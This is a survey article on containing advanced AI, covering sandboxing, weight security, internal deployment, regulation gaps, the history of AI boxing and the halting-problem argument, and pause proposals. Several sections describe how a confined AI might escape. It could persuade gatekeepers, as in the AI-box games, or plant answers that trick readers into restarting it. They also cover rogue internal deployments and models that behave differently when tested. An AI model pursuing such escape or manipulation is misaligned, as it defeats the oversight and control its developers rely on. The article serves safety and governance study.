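# Containing advanced AI: what has been proposed and what has been made binding

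## What containment means and what makes it binding

Containment of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means imposing external limits on what an AI system can reach, who can obtain it, or how capable a system anyone may build. Measures range from denying a program internet access to banning the training of larger models. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers proposed containment long before any legislature required it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

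### The objects of containment

A developer can contain a running system, the file from which the system runs, or the work of building the next one.

The usual way to contain a running system is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, tools and networks a program can reach. For example, a sandboxed coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself) might be able to edit one project folder but not open the company's email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the common ingredients: a partial view of the file system, limited network access, and no passwords or other credentials unless someone grants them. Permissions can also vary with the task. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has modes that range from full autonomy to requiring the user's approval for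 every action. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which disconnects a computer or network from all outside networks. Shutdown is also a form of containment, since an operator who ends the process stops whatever it is doing.

Isolating an AI makes it less useful. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that a sandbox that allowed no interaction would only test whether the AI could break out. The paper considers sealing the sandbox while the AI works on a scientific question, shutting the AI down, and only then opening the sandbox to read the answer. Even then, the AI could have written the answer to trick its readers into restarting it outside. Any useful sandbox therefore has an opening, and its strength depends on how well people control what passes through.

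Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Containing them means preventing theft and copying. A company might let its researchers experiment on a model only through a restricted interface, so that no single employee can copy the file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this design for AI developers such as Google DeepMind. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, limit its use or shut it down, and the new holder can retrain it to remove its safety measures. The same is true of weights that a company publishes, because nobody can recall them.

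Limits on development act earliest. For example, a rule could require companies to hold a licence before training a model with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists temporary pauses, permanent pauses, licensing and controls on the inputs to AI among existing proposals. Preventing a model from being trained removes the need to sandbox it or protect it from theft. It also means giving up the model's benefits, which is why limits on development are the most contested kind of containment.

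### Containment and alignment

Containment limits what an AI system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. It differs from alignment, which aims to make the system pursue the goals its developers intended. For example, an aligned coding agent leaves the payroll database alone because training has given it no tendency to interfere with it, while a contained agent does not have the database password.

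*Containment Verification* (2026) formalizes this distinction. The paper describes a layer of software between an AI and the outside world, through which the AI can act only by choosing from a fixed set of action types. A machine-checked proof shows that no sequence of those actions can make the layer produce an effect that the policy forbids. Because the proof covers every possible action, it holds regardless of the model's training or aims. However, the guarantee covers only effects that pass through the layer, and the paper recommends a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from bugs and bypasses.

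Many researchers want both alignment and containment, mainly because nobody can yet confirm that alignment has worked. Shah and colleagues propose to train an aligned model first, then treat it as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring, in case the training failed. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot give a quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence. Alignment also does not prevent someone who steals a model from retraining it.

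Containment alone can fail because supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities pull ahead of its supervisors', and a system that keeps looking for a way out needs to find only one. Combining containment with alignment helps most when their failures are independent, but they may not be. A model that can mislead the people who test its alignment might also mislead the people who monitor its sandbox.

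### Harm before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the system is already doing productive work, though only for the organisation that built it.

Rules for ordinary products tend to apply at the point of sale, which makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing or using it can endanger outsiders. Thieves may take the weights, employees may misuse the model, or an AI agent may misbehave during training or while working on the company's own systems. The essay adds that a company can end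 the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but after it stops training, it still has weights that someone could steal.

Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. More recently, Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). It then gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may connect a model to private code or allow it to launch training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies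 to have a growing incentive to keep their best systems internal, since a company that automates its own AI research can pull further ahead of its competitors.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides some outside evidence on how risky this is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR writes that the need for good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls. Between April and September 2026, AI systems in company tests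 and training runs acted on computers outside their intended environments, in incidents described in a later section.

A law that takes effect only on release covers none of this. Kwon and Casper find that the enforcement provisions of the proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act apply only once a company releases a system externally. It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out interpretations that include it and others that exclude it. The paper also warns that, although the Act places duties on developers before a covered model reaches the market, this does not settle whether it covers a model that never reaches the market.

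### From proposal to enforcement

A containment measure begins as a proposal, which obliges nobody. It may become a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no authority can compel the company to keep. Sixteen developers made such promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The next step is company policy, in which the developer turns the promise into procedures that specify what triggers them and which staff are responsible. The company can still rewrite this policy, even if it is detailed and sincere. The best-known policies are frontier safety frameworks, which set safeguards according to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches.

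A statute takes that freedom away, at least on paper. The last step is enforcement, when an authority orders someone to stop or penalises a breach. Until then, developers do not know how a regulator or court will interpret the law's vaguer words, or whether the regulator has the staff and the will to act.

Measures do not always follow these steps in order. A government may issue an enforceable order under existing powers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but its signatories use it to show that they comply with a binding Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage risk and to follow that description. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Such a law can make a company's policy enforceable whether the policy is strong or weak.

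### Five questions for any safeguard

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, breaks proposals down into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. It calls a proposal without the means to reach its goal "merely an aspiration". Five narrower questions help show whether a containment measure binds anyone: who is obliged, what triggers the duty, who checks compliance, who can order a stop, and what the consequences of a breach are.

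An invented rule, "Test dangerous models only on disconnected machines," leaves all five questions unanswered, even though it sounds strict. The table gives one possible set of answers and shows how the rule fails if any one of them is missing.

| Question | An answer that would work | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged? | Every frontier developer, and any contractor that tests models for one | The developer sends the model to an outside testing firm, which keeps its machines online |
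| What triggers the duty? | Training computation above a set amount, which the developer knows before any test | Only the test can show that the model is dangerous, so the developer runs the test online first |
| Who checks? | Government inspectors who can visit without notice and read the network logs | The developer certifies its own compliance, and nobody notices a live connection |
| Who can order a stop? | An agency that can halt the test the same day | An inspector finds the connection and writes a report while the test runs to its end |
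| What does a breach cost? | A penalty larger than the gain from testing sooner | The developer pays a small fine and treats it as a business expense |

One gap is enough to keep a containment rule from being binding, because its parts depend on each other. A penalty requires a finding that someone broke the rule, a finding requires an inspector, and an inspector needs a definition of what the rule covers.

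Actual laws have similar gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper find that neither defines the word. Neither law provides for independent verification. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and outsiders can't see systems that are used only internally. By comparison, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

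A rule can settle all five questions and still be bad. For example, testing on disconnected machines would reveal little about how a model behaves on the open internet, where many customers will use it.

### The dispute over early binding rules

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so lawmakers can err by acting too soon or too late. Those who would hold off on binding rules point out that tests carried out before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, so a law that prescribes today's tests could lock in poor ones. Rules also become outdated, because models improve from month to month while major legislation often takes years. Compute thresholds, for example, use training computation as a sign of capability, but developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computation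 when a model answers a question.

Delay also has drawbacks. People already use general-purpose AI in healthcare, research and education, and a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary deprives them of some benefit. A company that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one, and governments similarly worry about losing ground to less careful countries.

Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait for severe harms to occur before choosing a response. Some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, cannot be undone. Voluntary effort is also likely to fall short, even where managers mean well, because a company pays the full cost of its safeguards while much of the harm from an accident may fall on outsiders. Stix and colleagues point to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where oversight begins before a product leaves the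 laboratory. The comparison has limits, because regulators understand those hazards better than they understand AI. But waiting for better understanding assumes that the evidence will reach the public, and companies hold much of it. Laws on disclosure and incident reporting can make it public.

Rivalry is also an argument both for and against binding national rules. A company that wants to slow down loses ground if it does so alone, and a rule that binds all its domestic competitors removes that disadvantage. But the rule does not bind foreign competitors, and no national law can fully answer that objection.

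The worries about uncertain science and ageing rules apply most to laws that fix technical details, such as a number of operations or a particular test. They apply less to giving inspectors access or letting an agency order a stop, since those powers would remain useful as models change. Narayanan and colleagues suggest a cautious approach, in which governments invest first in what many proposals need, such as skilled staff, and keep their later options open. Another compromise is the conditional rule, which imposes nothing until a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. That reduces the drawbacks of legislating early, but it relies on tests to detect the ability when it appears, and the reliability of those tests is in doubt.

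## Containment as a thought experiment, 1965 to 2021

For several decades, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists debated whether people could keep control of an AI system much more intelligent than themselves. No such system existed to test, so they relied on analogies, informal games and proofs. Most doubted that containment would hold a vastly superior machine, though several thought it could help with earlier and weaker ones.

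### Control over a machine smarter than its makers

The idea of restraining a thinking machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who imagined people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought the human species should feel humbled even if people could do this.

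I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the problem its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

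Under Good's condition, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. This is circular, because they could rely on its advice only if it were already docile. A machine that was not docile might recommend safeguards that looked sound but did not work, and its less intelligent makers might not notice.

An article in Gizmodo points out that Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that later writers often leave out both this claim and the condition about docility. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) wrote that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict.

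Meanwhile, computer scientists were working on a smaller problem with ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. For example, a company that calculates its payroll with another firm's software does not want the software to send the salaries back to that firm. Preventing such leaks is hard because any effect that another program can observe might carry information, even if nobody designed it as a channel.

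The AI debate inherited the word "confinement" from this work. Lampson was concerned with information reaching outsiders, and his definition lets the program tell its caller anything. But a highly intelligent system also puts the caller at risk, because it could fully meet his definition and still give the caller advice that leads to disaster.

### The people guarding the system

That risk to the operator is central to an argument by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

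Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes one minute to read a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge thought that over years of its own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" for its masters that also happened to set it free.

The prisoner's only advantage is speed. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and believed that a better kind of mind, not just a faster one, would differ from ours far more profoundly. However fast it thinks, a prisoner who receives few messages may learn little about its guards, and guards who can pause the machine between messages can take away its extra time to think. The argument is more convincing when the operator keeps the system running and regularly acts on its recommendations. An operator would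 probably do both if the advice were good, since that is why anyone would build the system.

Many people doubted that a machine could persuade a guard who had decided not to release it. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the question into a game called the AI-box experiment. "Boxing" was by then a common name for keeping an AI in an isolated environment. Two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, one playing a confined AI and the other a gatekeeper who can release it. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum.

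Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both gatekeepers released him. The games had few rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy, but Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set for future players. The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count as a release. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including refusing without giving a reason, but has to stay in the conversation. By his own account, Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

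If one person can persuade another to do this in an evening, a much more capable system would presumably find it easier. The games are therefore some evidence against the claim that a determined guard can always say no. The evidence is not strong, because there were only five games, the same person played the AI each time, and there was no independent observer. The gatekeepers also knew that releasing the "AI" would not hurt anyone, so they stood to lose only a bet. Yudkowsky himself described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

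The players never published the transcripts. Yudkowsky argued that readers who saw the winning argument would say it would not have worked on them. But the secrecy prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in, or from training guards to respond better.

The rules also left out precautions that a real organisation could take. A single gatekeeper decided whether to release the AI and could not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper demanded a test of the AI's claims, the AI player decided the result. Yudkowsky suggested committees as a variation for others to try. A laboratory could go further and ensure that nobody who talks to the system can release it. The games tested one person's resolve, so they provide little evidence of how well such an arrangement would hold.

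### Limits on information

Another response is to stop the conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this option in a 2010 paper on the "singularity", his term for a runaway growth of machine intelligence like the one Good had described. He separated internal constraints, which shape what a system values, from external constraints, which govern its relations with people. As an external constraint, he proposed creating early AI systems inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely while researchers watched them and decided whether it was safe to give them access to the real world.

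Chalmers called the ideal version, in which nothing would escape from the simulation, a leakproof singularity. He concluded that this was "impossible, or at least pointless". People must at least observe a system to benefit from it, and observation carries information out of the simulation. A system that knows enough about its observers can choose its behaviour to influence them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, repeats Chalmers's phrase in its case against containment.

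Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what goes into the system as well as what comes out. He thought researchers should not communicate with it, and should tell it as little as possible about people or about the fact that someone designed its world. He warned that a system with access to human texts could model much of human psychology. Today's language models do not meet this condition, because developers train them on large amounts of human writing.

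Even with these precautions, Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He still recommended keeping the first systems in virtual worlds, where people could probably observe them for a time without giving them control of anything. Researchers could then relax the barriers in stages for systems that behaved well, beginning with limited communication, and leave the others isolated. He was more hesitant about switching those off, which he thought would amount to genocide if they were conscious, and suggested slowing them down instead.

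A detailed simulation takes a great deal of computing power, which limits how fast and how capable the systems inside it can become. Chalmers saw some benefit in slower progress, because it would give researchers time to study early systems before more powerful ones appeared.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at the University of Oxford, studied a less severe restriction, in which an AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Such an AI is called an "oracle". An oracle loses less from isolation than a robot or a trading program does, because it can do much of its work without outside connections. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

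An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might still have an incentive to influence the outside world. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that more computing resources could help an oracle answer questions, and that it might also benefit from controlling which questions people ask. He still preferred an oracle to a general-purpose agent. If developers knew that superintelligence was only a decade away, he wrote, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly constrained answers.

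An oracle might also answer dishonestly. Bostrom suggested building several, each with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all agreed. This would catch an error or a lie that only one produced, but it would not help if they shared the same flaw or if each could predict which false answer the others would give.

### Safety against usefulness

The size of the answer matters as much as its honesty. Suppose a drug company consults a confined AI system about new medicines. If the system can answer only yes or no, its answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to distinguish between two possibilities. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because spelling and grammar make many letters predictable, so a page of about 3,000 characters would carry about 3,000 bits.

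| | One yes-or-no answer | One page of text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible messages | 2 | About 2^3000, a number with more than 900 digits |
| What it can do for the users | Help them choose between options they already have, such as which of two compounds to test first | Describe a compound that they had not thought of, how to make it and why it should work |
| What it can do to them | Steer them to the worse of their own two options | Introduce a harmful option and make a persuasive case for it |
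| How they can check it | By running the test, since the answer contains no reasons | By running the test and by examining the reasons |

The company could get more from the yes-or-no system by asking more questions. Twenty answers can identify one compound from a list of 1,048,576, if the company already has the list and halves it with each question. But the restriction weakens at the same rate. After 3,000 answers, the system could have conveyed as much information as a page of text. A limit on each answer therefore does little without a limit on the total number of answers, although users who ask narrow questions keep more control over the subject than users who read whatever the system writes.

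The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure its consequences. A false "yes" to the question "Is this drug safe for every patient?" could injure thousands of people, even though it is much shorter than a dishonest essay about poetry that might injure nobody. An operator has to consider what people will do with an answer as well as how long it is.

Sometimes a longer answer is safer. If someone asks whether 8,051 is a prime number and the system replies only "no", the user has to trust it or redo the work, but if it adds "it is 83 times 97", the user can check by multiplying. The extra output helps here because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. It helps less with a complicated drug design, where a mistake could be as hard to find as the design itself.

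Today's coding agents produce far more than a page of text. They write software that computers run, often before a person has read all of it. Much of their value to customers comes from this, so limiting them to very short answers would amount to withdrawing the product.

### From thought experiments to specifications

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom grouped several methods of limiting what an AI system can do under the name "capability control". Boxing restricts the channels through which a system can affect the world. Stunting restricts its abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the system down if they detect signs of danger. Bostrom also included incentive methods, which place a system in surroundings where cooperating serves its own goals.

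These methods fail in different ways. Stunting can leave a system too weak to be useful, or a capable system may work out the information its developers withheld. A tripwire works only if its designers anticipated the right warning signs and operators don't just restart the system after a quick repair. Incentives depend on knowing what the system wants. Bostrom regarded capability control as a supplement to "motivation selection", his term for roughly what researchers now call alignment.

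*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, moved the subject closer to engineering. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper describes a container as an addition or change to the software an AGI runs on that keeps certain conditions true whatever the AGI does. For example, a developer might require that a program never communicates with a machine outside the test.

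The container should show developers exactly what the AGI interacts with and prevent any interaction they did not expect. If the AGI gets past one barrier, or explores parts of its computing environment that it has no reason to visit, the container should detect this, halt the AGI and alert the developers. After a test, developers should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state, so that nothing the AGI left behind can affect the next test.

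All of this has to work even if the AGI is much more intelligent than its developers expected. This is the hardest requirement to confirm, because a container that has held weaker systems may still fail with a stronger one. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy acknowledged that no available software met all their requirements. They believed that developers could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new components, but they did not demonstrate one.

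A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) proposed principles for sandboxing programs at every level of intelligence. The containers were meant to protect against information leaks, cyberattacks launched from inside and social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping. The paper thus included Vinge's and Yudkowsky's concern about manipulation in a software specification. Even good software can address that concern only in part, because it can record a conversation or restrict who takes part but cannot make the participants immune to persuasion.

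Three years later, Yampolskiy concluded in his own survey that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. He quoted an earlier statement that researchers seemed to have reached a consensus that confinement could not last, but that statement was one reading of the literature, not a poll. His conclusion is compatible with the earlier engineering work, because a container could be good enough for testing an early AGI and still fail to hold a superintelligence permanently.

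### The halting-problem argument

The most formal claim that containment must fail comes from the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues, who circulated *Superintelligence cannot be contained* in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. They assume, in containment's favour, that people could write a perfectly reliable set of strategies, in a precise programming language, for preventing a superintelligence from harming anyone. They then ask whether people could guarantee that it would stay contained.

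The answer draws on Turing's work on the halting problem. Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten and then ends, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number with no stopping rule. The halting problem is to find a general method that always correctly determines which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists.

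In brief, the reasoning starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect halting-checker. A programmer can then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt if it received its own text. If the checker predicts that it would halt, Contrary runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it would run forever, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, the checker's prediction about it is wrong in either case, so a perfect halting-checker cannot exist.

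Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. They define a function, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D and decides whether running R on D would harm humans. Their proof shows that this function cannot work for every program:

1. Assume that a perfect harm-checker exists. It always gives an answer, and the answer is always correct, for any program and any input.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T only performs a calculation and has no effect on the outside world. Nobody knows whether T will halt when it runs on I.
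3. Write a new program that first runs T on I. If that calculation finishes, the new program goes on to do something harmful.
4. If T halts, the new program reaches its harmful step. If T runs forever, the new program never gets there and harms nobody.
5. Ask the harm-checker about the new program. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
6. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I. The same method would work for any other program and input, which contradicts the result of Turing and Church. The perfect harm-checker therefore cannot exist.

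Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Suppose, for example, that T tests the even numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception. The new program then does harm only if an exception exists, so a perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to classify the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that containment requires solving this harming problem, because a system guarding a superintelligence must identify which computations would hurt people before it can prevent them. No procedure can do that correctly for every possible program, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

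### What the proof leaves possible

The mathematics is sound, but the paper's title suggests more than the proof establishes. As *On Controllability of AI* notes, the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but operators can contain a particular system without one.

Physical isolation does not require anyone to predict what a program will do. Disconnecting a computer from other machines limits its program in the same way whether or not the program halts, so the halting problem does not undermine an air gap. An air gap, which scientists would demand as policy in 2026, may still fail for other reasons, such as a careless employee or an undiscovered connection.

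The proof requires a checker that correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless" for every program. An operator could instead use a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and run only the programs it has shown to be harmless. Such a checker might never approve a harmful program, and its only mistakes would be refusals of safe ones. In the extreme case, it would refuse every program, which is perfectly safe but has no benefit. A practical checker has to approve enough useful programs to be worth having, which is the same trade-off as between a single bit and a page of text.

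Operators can also restrict which programs they check. A program must finish if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and each step inside the loop finishes. A checker can find out whether a self-contained program will attempt a forbidden action in its first million steps by running a simulated copy for that many steps. *Containment Verification* takes another approach, checking the barrier instead of the AI.

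The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but a real computer has finitely many possible states. If a program running without outside input returns to exactly the same state, it will repeat itself forever, so a checker could in principle decide whether it halts by watching for a repeated state. This is infeasible for all but tiny machines, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

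The argument also has little to do with superintelligence. The same proof rules out a perfect harm-checker for ordinary software, yet engineers still verify specific safety properties of programs that control aircraft or trains, because they choose programs and properties they can analyse. Large AI models are much harder to analyse in this way, but that difficulty comes from the models and the available tools, and the halting problem does not establish it.

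The more serious practical difficulty may be that nobody has a precise definition of harm to humans that a computer could apply to every situation. Alfonseca and colleagues set this problem aside in their best-case assumption. A checker can look for defined events, such as an attempt to open a network connection. But whether a piece of financial advice or a proposed drug will hurt someone depends on people, institutions and biology, which a computer can simulate only imperfectly. A checker with flawless logic could still miss the harm because its description of the world was wrong.

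### An operator who wants containment

Most of these works are about whether a capable system could defeat an operator trying to contain it. They usually assume that the operator wants to succeed and can afford to. In Yudkowsky's games, the gatekeeper receives money for keeping the AI confined and has no product to sell. Babcock and colleagues wrote their guidelines for researchers who would choose to use safety software. The halting-problem argument even assumes that the work of finding good control strategies is already done.

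It was reasonable to begin with technical feasibility, because if containment were impossible, there would be little point in discussing how to pay for it or who should require it. But even a technically sound container protects people only while the operator keeps using it, and the operator may have good commercial reasons to stop. In the earlier illustration, a drug company that receives only yes-or-no answers would fall behind a competitor whose system designs new compounds. The drug company might allow longer answers even if its system had not tried to persuade anyone.

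Vinge saw this problem in 1993. Besides physical confinement, he considered building strict rules into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. He also doubted that legal bans would work, arguing that the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not examine whether rivals could agree on common limits or check each other's compliance.

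Chalmers also recognised that commercial, intellectual or military rivalry could lead people to ignore the constraints he was proposing. He reported that most of the cadets and staff he spoke with at the US military academy at West Point expected their government not to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because preventing it would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He largely set aside how to impose constraints and concentrated on which ones would be beneficial in principle.

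In suggesting a single machine under the United Nations, Good at least named an authority other than the builder. Later papers say much less about outside authority. In these papers, the operator typically decides how strict the container should be, judges whether it is working and faces no penalty for opening it.

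## Calls to halt or cap development, from 2023

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Unlike most earlier writing on containment, it called for a pause that outsiders could verify. It also asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not agree to one quickly.

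The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. Work on making existing systems more accurate and reliable could continue.

The trigger was hard to apply. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and a developer learns how powerful a new model is only after training at least part of it. The signatories also did not say who would carry out the verification.

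The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two co-authors, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng preferred regulating products to stopping research. Others argued that a pause would let Chinese developers catch up, or that chips would keep improving during it, so progress would jump when it ended. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

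No major developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its schedule, which nobody outside OpenAI could check. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and released it in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month, less than four months after the letter appeared.

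### From a pause to a prohibition

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a firmer demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Wozniak and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with hundreds of other public figures.

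The 2023 letter called for a pause with a fixed minimum length, which would have stopped work already under way. The prohibition in the 2025 statement has no end date, but it does not affect today's products, which may have made the statement easier to sign. For now, any developer can comply by saying that its next model will not be superintelligent. The statement also does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Later sections cover the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, and "Pacing the Frontier", a scientists' letter, both from the second half of 2026.

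### Suleyman's containment problem

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, used "containment" in *The Coming Wave* (2023, written with Michael Bhaskar) to mean a society's ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or spread. This is much broader than confining one program in a sandbox. Suleyman asked whether people could keep control of AI and synthetic biology as these became cheap and common, and he counted laws, company structures, treaties and professional culture among the means.

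He doubted it because useful technologies have historically almost always become cheaper and spread. Rulers who resisted them, such as the Ottoman sultans who restricted printing, only delayed them. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, partly because they are enormously expensive and difficult to make. AI is harder to contain because it has uses in almost every field, improves quickly, can act with some autonomy and gives small groups powers that once required a state. National rivalry, profit, the habit of open publication and researchers' ambition also drive its development.

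Suleyman nevertheless insisted that containment must be possible, because he found the alternatives unacceptable. Uncontrolled spread could let a small group cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered pathogen. Governments that feared this might turn to mass surveillance. Giving up the technology would deprive societies of the growth and medical advances they need. He therefore recommended safety research, audits, licensing and international agreements, and suggested using the few companies that make advanced chips as a choke point to gain time. His argument explains why people would want containment but gives no evidence that it is possible, and most of the history in the book suggests that it is not.

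His later statements are closer to the narrower sense of the word. In a November 2025 essay announcing a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", he distinguished containing a system from aligning it, and wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer on how to do either with a system designed to keep getting smarter. The following month he said Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control. This commitment is voluntary, and Microsoft would decide when the condition applied. In January 2026 he argued on X that containment has to come before alignment, because nobody can steer something they do not control.

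### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, contains fifteen articles of sample text. Its writers say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses, but the draft is specific enough to test against the five questions for a binding safeguard.

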